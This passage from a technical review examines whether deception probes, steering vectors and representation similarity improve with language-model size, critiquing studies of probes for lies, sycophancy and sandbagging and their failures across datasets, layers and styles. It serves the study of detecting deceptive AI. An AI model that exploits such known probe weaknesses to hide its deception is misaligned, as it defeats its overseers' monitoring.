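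The Mahalanobis cosine also mixes alignment with class separation, which a study of model size needs to measure separately. In the earlier example, where the probe's ordinary cosine with the best direction was 0.5, doubling the separation between the classes raises the Mahalanobis cosine from 0.79 to 0.92 without changing the angle, assuming equal scatter in all directions and equally large classes. A higher value in a larger model could therefore mean better alignment or only wider separation. Using the covariance around the class averages for Σ would avoid this by keeping the value at 0.5.

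The same objection applies to the ordinary cosines in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They may understate how much the tasks share, and may do so by different amounts in models whose variance is spread differently.

### Post-training and size

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained ones. The table gives the AUROC on sycophantic lies for probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth.

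| Llama model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The 70B base model scored the same as the 8B one, and the post-trained 70B model scored 0.03 higher than the post-trained 8B model. Post-training lowered the score by 0.15 in the 8B model and 0.12 in the 70B model. The scores were far enough below 1 that a real benefit of size could have shown up. If larger models had a more general representation of falsehood that also covered answers given to please an expert, the 70B base model should have scored higher than the 8B one.

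This comparison is cleaner than most because it uses one developer's models and compares each post-trained model with its own base, but it covers only two sizes and one kind of lie. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same drop. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed it only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the size of the effect depends partly on how one trains the probe.

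Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. This is only a correlation so far, because they did not undo the change and check whether the sycophancy stopped. Their result is a problem for size trends that mix base and post-trained models, because an effect of training could easily be mistaken for one of size.

### Three deception datasets in Gemma 3

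Kumar (2026) makes the strongest claim that abstraction declines with size, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Kumar trained probes on the post-trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which share one basic design. The study used three datasets. The first contains factual questions, with a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) that tells the model to answer either honestly or falsely. The second contains role-play that requires a character to deceive. In the third, the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief.

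Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset, even in the 1B model, so larger models could barely improve on that. The probes scored much lower on other datasets, and those scores showed no steady trend with model size.

| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Questions → belief contradiction | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
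| Role-play → questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → belief contradiction | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction → questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief contradiction → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become increasingly separate in larger models. The score from role-play to belief contradiction fits this conclusion best, falling from 0.854 at 4B to 0.222 at 27B. But the average score rises slightly up to 12B, so the overall decline depends on the 27B model alone.

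The role-play direction in the 27B model is still quite informative about belief contradiction, but it ranks the examples backwards, as the probe for plain statements did with negated ones. With its sign reversed, the 27B probe would have an AUROC of 0.778 instead of 0.222, almost as high as the 0.797 of the 1B probe. Some feature probably accompanies deception in the role-play dataset and honesty in the other. A similar reversal occurs even at 1B, where the probe trained on questions scored 0.217 on belief contradiction.

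A badly chosen layer could also produce reversed scores. Kumar reports that retraining the probes for the 12B and 27B models at the layer that suited the test dataset lowered the average AUROC by 0.05 and 0.03 respectively. However, the averages before this change (0.711 and 0.602) do not match the 0.58 and 0.42 in the table, so it is unclear how reliable this check is. Al Zami and colleagues found that the choice of layer reversed a result in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40 on lies about hazardous knowledge.

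### One direction or many

Kumar also claims to have rejected the idea that deception lies along a single direction. The main evidence is that a probe restricted to the first principal component of the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components scored 0.91 to 0.99. But a logistic probe on the full activation scored at least 0.998 on the same data, and it also uses a single direction, since it computes w·x + b. Adding components lets the probe fit a better single direction rather than use several.

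Activations may vary more with topic or style than with honesty, so the first principal component can miss the best direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, showed that variance is a poor guide to which components help detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Using 8 to 15 well-chosen components out of 100 raised its AUROC by about 0.22 on reports about insider trading and by 0.23 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The same number of components with the highest variance did much worse on both. They needed labels from the test data to choose the components, so this isn't a practical detector, but it shows that an 8B model contained a direction that transferred better than the one the ordinary probe found.

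A second test by Kumar cannot detect a common direction, if it works as the description suggests. Kumar subtracted each honest activation from its deceptive counterpart and tested whether the principal components of these differences were larger than expected by chance. To estimate the chance level, Kumar randomly reversed the signs of the differences. A reversed vector still lies on the same line, so if all the differences pointed the same way, they would vary along that line at least as much after the random reversals as before, and the largest component would not exceed the chance level. In every dataset, the largest component was no larger than the chance level.

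None of this shows that deception has one general direction. The transfer scores are evidence that three separately trained probes learned different things. Kumar could check whether a common direction also exists by training a probe on two of the datasets and testing it on the third, at each model size.

### Detecting the instruction

In Kumar's first dataset, every supposedly deceptive answer follows an instruction to answer falsely, but 29% to 41% of these, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. The probes rated these failed lies as deceptive as successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones in the 4B model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model. As Kumar acknowledges, the probes seem to detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it.

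The check for successful lies was crude because it only searched for the exact text of the expected answer. When the 4B model said that *South Pacific* was set during "World War II", the check counted this as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". A few such errors would not change the conclusion, since the scores for the two groups are nearly the same.

If the probes recognise the instruction to lie, perfect scores at 1B are unsurprising, since even a small model has to represent its instructions. The same problem affects *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. The honest prompts contained filler to match the lying prompts in length, which rules out length as a cue, but a direction for "I have been told to lie" would transfer between languages as well as a direction for lying.

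### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, and applied the probes trained on plain answers. The average AUROC was 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. Kumar attributes this to larger models following the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probes had learned.

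Varied training data seemed to fix the poor result at 27B. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B on the four styles left out. Kumar infers that the poor result came entirely from narrow training data.

The same experiment suggests that the choice of layer was the main cause of the 27B probe's low score. When Kumar moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, a version trained only on plain answers averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore came before the training data changed. The comparable probe at 4B averaged 0.91, so the larger model was no longer at a disadvantage. Styled training data then raised both models' scores on unseen styles by a further 0.06. The experiment shows that varied data helps, but it gives little reason to think that model size makes a probe either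 fragile or robust.

### Probes that improve with size

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a much clearer benefit of size. They asked models to write a persuasive argument for either the correct answer or a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then used a linear probe on the last token to classify whether the argument was deceptive. The probe's accuracy was near chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, below 0.7 at 3 billion and about 0.8 in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion. It reached about 0.9 in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning.

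The prompts probably explain why these results differ from Kumar's, whose probes were nearly perfect in a 1B model. Boxo and colleagues used the same wording for correct and wrong answers, so their probe could not rely on detecting an instruction to deceive. It had to detect that the model was defending a wrong answer, which is possible only if the model knows the right one. A 1.5B model that doesn't know the answer to an exam question argues for either option in the same way.

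The rise may therefore reflect knowledge more than any change in how models represent deception. Repeating the experiment with only questions that all the models answer correctly could test this. Small models also followed the instructions less well. An evaluator judged only 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses deceptive, against 79.2% for the largest. If the rest of the arguments labelled deceptive were honest, a perfect detector would reach 83% accuracy at 1.5B and 90% at 14B. Poor compliance could therefore explain a small part of the gap, but not a rise from 50% to 80%.

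Boxo and colleagues also report that larger models have more directions for deception, from 20 in a 3B model to nearly 100 in 7B and 14B models. They repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations, counting the rounds until accuracy fell to chance. This count is hard to interpret because removing a single direction can be enough. If one instead removes the difference between the two classes' mean activations, μ⁺ − μ⁻, the classes have the same mean, and no logistic probe can then fit those data better than a constant guess. The number of rounds mostly measures how far the successive probe directions are from this one. Wider models also have more dimensions in which the next probe can find a remaining difference between the classes.

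Boxo and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of argument, so their trend concerns how well probes can decode deception, not whether a probe trained on one kind of deception works on another.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The lies about hazardous knowledge in Liars' Bench allow a stricter test than any of these. In them, a model claims not to know an answer that it knows, while in some of the honest cases it makes the same claim truthfully. In the full set, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also ran the test on just the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer."

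Al Zami and colleagues tried two kinds of direction, neither of which used labelled lies. A persona direction is the model's average activation while it plays dishonest characters minus its average while it plays honest ones. A knowledge direction comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, always followed by the same denial. As a baseline, they scored 1,000 random directions and noted the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded.

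| Model | Parameters | Persona direction, average over datasets | Knowledge direction, same-worded denials | Random baseline for those denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.900 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.899 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.441 | 0.602 | 0.584 |

The persona direction worked well in Llama and Gemma across several kinds of lie, but when the wording was fixed, it did no better in Llama than the best random directions. On those lies, it had mostly tracked the words of a denial. The knowledge direction clearly beat the baseline in Mistral and Llama, but only just in Qwen. The Gemma result is uncertain because it rests on 34 lies. For both Gemma and Qwen, the researchers had to reconstruct the set of matching replies, and Gemma's share only an opening sentence.

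Neither column follows model size. The largest model has by far the lowest persona score, even though a second set of prompts made it play its roles much more consistently. The knowledge direction did best in the smallest model. The models come from four developers, so differences in training could hide a modest effect of size, but about three times as many parameters clearly weren't enough to make either direction reliable.

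## Steering in small and large models

A probe can detect a concept that the model never uses, so the fact that probes work better in larger models doesn't show that concept directions have more influence in those models. Steering tests that influence directly. If larger models represent concepts more linearly and abstractly, steering should work on more concepts and in more contexts as models grow. The evidence is mixed. In LLaMA-2, difference-in-means truth directions changed the 13B model's answers at least as much as the 70B model's, and in Llama-3.1-8B the most general truth direction slightly worsened the model's choices. Comparing models of different sizes also requires deciding what counts as the same intervention in each.

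### A fixed coefficient is a different intervention in each model

Steering usually replaces the activation h at one layer with h′ = h + αd, where d is the difference-in-means direction. Researchers usually report the coefficient α in raw units, so the length of the added vector αd depends on the model.

A steering vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation, because each layer rescales the activation before processing it. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to an activation of length 50 turns the activation by about 11 degrees. If the activation has length 200, the same vector turns it by about 3 degrees.

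Wu and colleagues measured the ratio ‖d‖/‖h‖ in Qwen3 models of different sizes. It varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no steady relation to size. A raw coefficient of 1 therefore adds a vector 12% as long as the activation in one model and 27% as long in another. To make the interventions comparable, they used

h′ = h + c‖h‖d,

where d now has length 1. With c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation in every model. This equalises the length of the push but not necessarily its effect, because later layers may amplify or dampen the same relative change to different degrees.

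The effect of steering rises and then falls as the strength c increases, and the best strength differs between models and concepts. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B without steering wrote a short story about a woman looking out at her garden. When the model was steered with a direction for Paris at c = 0.2, the woman looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower instead. At c = 0.35, the text broke down into repetitions of "Parisian".

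### An apparent rise in Qwen3

Wu and colleagues first steered five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) without these corrections. They added raw directions with a raw coefficient at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the target word's first token. The gain in probability grew steadily with model size, so steerability seemed to emerge with scale.

The readout was one problem. Equal changes in log-odds produce very different changes in probability, depending on the starting point. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 1% to 2.7%, but raises 30% to 54%. A larger model could thus show a larger gain just because it already considered the target word more likely. Wu and colleagues replaced this readout with the change in

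log p(target) − log p(control),

for example with words about Paris as the target and words about Tokyo as the control. This also stops a direction from scoring well by making the model mention cities in general.

The choice of layer and strength also affected the comparison between model sizes. Wu and colleagues counted a concept as steerable if its direction favoured the target, the control's direction favoured the control, and random directions did neither. At two-thirds of the model's depth and c = 1, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts were steerable, from the smallest model to the largest, which could be mistaken for a decline with size. They then used 24 concepts, chose the layer and strength on three quarters of them, and tested on the rest. The shares became 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth, so the original layer had been too shallow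 for all of them.

With these corrections, the average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of parameters, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that raw units, readout and operating point together produced the original trend, and that correcting any one of them removes it.

Their breakdown of the causes only partly supports this conclusion. It compares raw with normalised units, and a fixed operating point with a selected one, but all four combinations use the new readout. So it shows that changing the readout is enough to remove the trend, but does not test the other two corrections on their own. "Removes" here means only that the trend is no longer statistically significant. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which barely includes zero.

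### What the corrected test could have missed

Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings. Over that range, a slope of 0.31 per doubling would add 1.4 to the effect, and a slope of 0.73 would add 3.3. The average effect in the five models is about 12, so the test could have missed an improvement of more than a quarter. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

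Even this may be optimistic, because the interval comes from resampling concepts and treats the five models as fixed. The models' average effects, in order of size, are 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The drop from the second model to the third is several times larger than any rise the fitted slope predicts. An ordinary regression on these five averages gives nearly the same slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3. Separately trained models vary so much that testing more concepts would not be enough to reveal a modest effect of size.

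Steering still works in much larger models. The table gives the average effects for all 17 models in the study.

| Family | Up to 14 billion parameters | 24 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 | — |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |
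| Qwen2.5 | — | 72B: 7.1 |

All five effects in the last column are significantly above zero. Three of them are lower than those of every smaller model in the same family, but this is not good evidence of a decline, because Wu and colleagues searched only three steering strengths for the larger models, from 0.5 to 2, instead of five from 0.25 to 4. A model that responds best to a strength below 0.5 would therefore score too low. They also ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision, although a check on the 32B model suggests that this made little difference.

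The measure is also lenient, because a direction can strongly favour Paris over Tokyo at a strength that would ruin any longer text. In the story about Paris, Llama-3.1-8B was already repeating itself at c = 0.35, but the search for larger models started at c = 0.5. Many of the sentences used to compute the directions also contained the concept's name, so part of the effect may come from the word rather than from an abstract concept.

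### A rise in Pythia

Billa (2026) reports in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that the number of steerable concepts, out of 23 tested, rises from 5 in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 9 in the one with 2.8 billion, with no further rise at 6.9 billion. Each concept has two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" for continents. Billa computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer, added it to the model's activations on prompts whose answer was the other word, and measured how much more probable the target word became.

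The count of steerable concepts comes from the logit lens rather than from these interventions. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. Billa counted a concept as steerable if, at the best layer, the logit lens produced the correct word for more than 10% of prompts.

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
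| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average logit-lens accuracy | 5.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Average gain in probability from steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The last row shows the gain from steering. It more than triples from the smallest model to the next smallest, but it is as large in the 410M model as in the 6.9B model. The measured effect therefore does not rise steadily with size, and over most of this range it conflicts little with the Qwen3 result.

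The rise in logit-lens accuracy may mostly reflect how many facts the models have learned. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found the correct word for 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the type of question, but for at most 17% of those it answered incorrectly. Larger Pythia models have learned more facts, so the correct word should appear more often even if their representations of the concepts they have learned are no more linear.

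### A decline in OLMo and Llama 2

Two other comparisons favour smaller models. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They wanted examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, so they needed varied and coherent text as well as the target behaviour. They scored each set of answers by the harmonic mean of steering success S, coherence C and diversity D,

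score = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D).

Four behaviours and four ways of computing the direction gave 16 configurations. The 7B model scored significantly higher in eight and the 32B model in two, with no significant difference in the other six. All 16 compare the same two models, so they are not independent tests of the effect of size. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo.

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding or subtracting the mean difference between its activations on paired, contrasting examples. On questions about refusal, steering became less effective as the models grew. It worked best in early to middle layers. At every size, subtracting the difference had a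 stronger effect than adding it.

| Study | Models | Target of steering | Measure of success | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 24 concepts, such as Paris | Target words against control words | No detectable trend |
| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 23 pairs of answers | Probability of the target word | Stronger than at 160M, but no clear rise from 410M |
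| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo-2, 7B and 32B | Four undesirable behaviours | Success, coherence and diversity of long answers | Usually worse |
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Refusal | Choice of matching answers | Weaker |

### Why the comparisons disagree

The way steering strength is measured could make steering's effect either rise or decline with model size. Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten coefficients, from 0.1 to 1.0, in both OLMo models. In one of their methods the direction has length 1, so the added vector has the same length in both models but is smaller relative to the activations in the model where those are longer. They also steered at every layer, so the vector is added more times in a deeper model. The same coefficient could therefore be too weak for one model and too strong for the other. Contrastive activation addition also conventionally uses coefficients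 that aren't adjusted for activation length, so the same problem could affect the Llama 2 comparison.

The choice of concepts can matter more than model size. In Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues found an average effect of 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts. That difference is about four times the rise from the smallest model to the largest at the upper end of their interval. Refusal differs from a concept such as Paris because it comes largely from training a model as an assistant. Developers may train refusal more thoroughly into some models, which would make it harder to change for reasons unrelated to how models represent concepts.

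The measure of success can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose steering gives one model scores of 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for diversity, and another model 0.6 for all three. The second model has the higher harmonic mean (0.60 against 0.25), although the first shows the target behaviour more strongly. A test of the next word would favour the first model, because it does not measure repetition in longer text.

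This does not fully explain the OLMo result, because the 7B model also had higher average success when Deshpande and colleagues ignored coherence and diversity. They did not repeat the comparison with steering strengths measured relative to the length of the activations, so unequal units could still explain the result.

The decline in Llama 2 also remains unexplained. It does not seem to apply to every concept in that family, since truth directions in the 70B model still had strong effects. Researchers could measure how much of the decline comes from the method by repeating the OLMo and Llama 2 experiments with the normalised formula and searching for the best layer and strength separately in each model. If the larger models still responded less to steering, that would be evidence against the claim that their concept directions give better control.

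### When a readable concept is hard to steer

An accurate probe does not guarantee that steering will work at the same layer. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa trained probes on five types of question, including arithmetic and capital cities. Accuracy was above 93% at every layer, yet adding the corresponding directions at early layers had no effect on the output. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

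The logit lens was a much better guide. Let C(h) be the logits from applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to an activation h. If this readout is approximately linear, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Adding d should favour the target word only if C(d) gives that word a high score. For the direction for odd and even numbers in Gemma-2-2B, more than 13,000 other tokens score higher than "odd". Steering along this direction had almost no effect, although the logit lens found the correct answer for 27% of prompts at its best layer.

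Across about two dozen concepts in each of five models, peak logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both values are near zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Logit-lens accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B also predicted which concepts were easiest to steer in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.85, so mostly the same concepts are steerable in the smaller model and the larger ones.

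This result may not extend beyond single words. The logit lens measures how well an activation predicts the next word, and Billa measured steering by the next word's probability, so the two measures are closely related. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at each layer. This separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect, and steering already worked in the middle layers. Linear readability may therefore predict steering better for behaviours that shape a whole answer than for single words.

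### Separation, scatter and agreement

In a thesis on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) also found that readability predicts steering. The behaviours came from two-choice questions about an assistant's conduct and personality. For each one, Braun computed a difference-in-means direction, projected the training activations onto it, and measured

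d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections for answers with and without the behaviour, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. A higher d′ went with more reliable steering.

Each pair of answers gives an activation difference, and the steering direction is the average of these differences. Agreement in direction among the differences also predicted a larger steering effect and fewer prompts that responded in the opposite way. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so if different prompts need different changes, the average may suit none of them well.

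Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict the result on separation. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. They describe this difference as between activations in one place and between the examples' trait scores in another, so it is unclear which they measured. Either way, they did not divide it by the scatter, whereas Braun did. Without that step, a behaviour can have a larger difference even though its examples overlap much more. For example, a difference of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 gives d′ = 1, while a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives d′ = 4.

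Braun's findings suggest a way to test whether larger models represent behaviours more linearly. If they do, the differences between paired examples should point in more similar directions, and steering should be more reliable. Neither Braun nor Bas and Novak compared model sizes, and the studies that did compare them did not report how similar these directions were. Measuring this in the OLMo and Llama 2 models would show whether steering weakened because the directions became less consistent or because the added vectors were the wrong length.

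### Steering in a new context

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether directions for 36 writing styles carry over to new tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed each direction from answers written with and without the style to general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They tuned the layer and strength on the same kind of question, then used the directions to steer summaries and emails.

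Many styles became much weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and the use of headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Results varied widely even on the original questions, where a formal tone, bullet points and capital letters were among the easiest styles to produce, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text. Steering adds the same vector throughout, but rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

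A direction that performs poorly in a new task may still be right for it, because the steering strength was tuned on short answers to general questions and summaries may need a different strength. Subbiah and colleagues also judged the new tasks with different language models and rating scales from those they used for the original answers, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Retuning the strength for summaries and using the same judge throughout would better test whether the direction transfers.

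The wording of the training examples seems to explain less of the unreliability. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples or a supplied answer. For a given behaviour, different kinds of prompt produced clearly different directions, but each kind worked about equally well overall and they tended to succeed on the same behaviours. A behaviour may therefore have several usable directions, and a low cosine similarity between two of them does not mean that either will fail.

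Some targets also require knowledge that a single added vector may not supply. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting the model to adopt a character or trait. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Steering also made answers less relevant to the question, with an average score of 44, versus about 80 for prompting. Imitating a particular person requires different facts in different answers, so it is a poor test of whether one direction represents a concept.

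Both models in the experiment on writing styles have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether directions carry over to other tasks better in larger models. The Qwen2.5 family also includes a 72B model, which would allow a direct test. One could compute directions for the same styles in both sizes, tune the steering strength separately for each model and task, and compare how much of the original effect remains in summaries and emails.

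## Similarity between separately trained models

Researchers tested nearly every direction discussed so far in the model they computed it from. Each model has its own activation space, so a truth direction from LLaMA-2-13B has no meaning in LLaMA-2-70B. But if larger models converge on the same arrangement of concepts, researchers could apply what they learn about a concept in one model to another. Convergence alone would not make concepts more abstract, because two models could share an arrangement in which truth has a different direction for each topic.

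### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which neural networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in training data, objective and type of input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by describing an image and its caption as two projections of the same underlying reality. A network that models images well and one that models text well should therefore both come to model that reality.

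Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured whether images with similar activations had captions with similar activations. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) recounts that this agreement was greater for language models that predicted text better.

Researchers measure such agreement with two main kinds of score. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Zhou and colleagues used for monolingual models, is a global score based on all pairs of items. Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each of n items and a column for each entry, and let Y be the same for the other model. After subtracting each column's average,

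CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is a local score. For each item i, let N_X(i) be the k items closest to it in one model and N_Y(i) the k closest in the other. Then

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

With k = 10, an item contributes 0.3 if three of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The distances to those neighbours don't affect the score.

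The main evidence for the hypothesis came from mKNN. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' own remark that CKA showed only "a very weak trend".

### Unrelated representations with high scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that greater model width and depth can raise similarity scores even between representations that have nothing in common.

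Suppose X and Y each contain n rows of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products that average zero, but its square averages n. There are d² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd². The same kind of count gives about nd(n + d) for both ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖². The score for two unrelated models is therefore about

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

For mKNN, the expected score of unrelated models is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the two scores behave very differently:

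| Width | CKA of unrelated models | mKNN of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias depends roughly on their effective dimensionality rather than their width. With an effective dimensionality of 100, unrelated models have a CKA of only about 0.09. The table therefore exaggerates the bias for real models, but models whose activations spread over more dimensions still get higher scores because of it. The bias is probably why the monolingual models still scored 0.17 on shuffled sentences.

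Depth adds to this bias because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If chance scores vary by σ, the best of M comparisons exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M). Pairing a 24-layer vision model with a 32-layer language model gives 768 comparisons, and pairing it with an 80-layer one gives 1,920. The extra comparisons raise the bound on the excess by only 7%, so width is probably the larger problem.

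Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. They compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the best one, T.
2. They shuffle the items in one model, so that each caption belongs to a random image. They apply the same shuffle to all of that model's layers, recompute every score, and again keep the best.
3. They repeat this, for example 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
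4. They report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1, and a score typical of shuffled data becomes 0. Suppose τ equals the chance values in the table, and three pairs of models have raw CKA scores of 0.36, 0.60 and 0.84 at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The raw scores look like strong convergence with size, but the corrected score is 0.20 at every width. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best score would not be enough, because picking the best pair also introduces bias.

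### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs, each consisting of one vision model and one language model. For each score, they computed the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability.

| Score | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
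| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Which items are nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities between shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, while the similarity in neighbours remains. They also tested a version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby items and found no alignment after correction. So the models match in which items are close together but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on the same local neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

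The corrected global correlations are not zero, and the 204 pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same models. A weak global trend is still possible. The fall from 0.86 to 0.45 also overstates how much the correction weakens the original evidence, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mKNN. The high raw correlation for CKA fits their remark about a very weak trend, since a correlation measures how consistently a score rises rather than how steeply.

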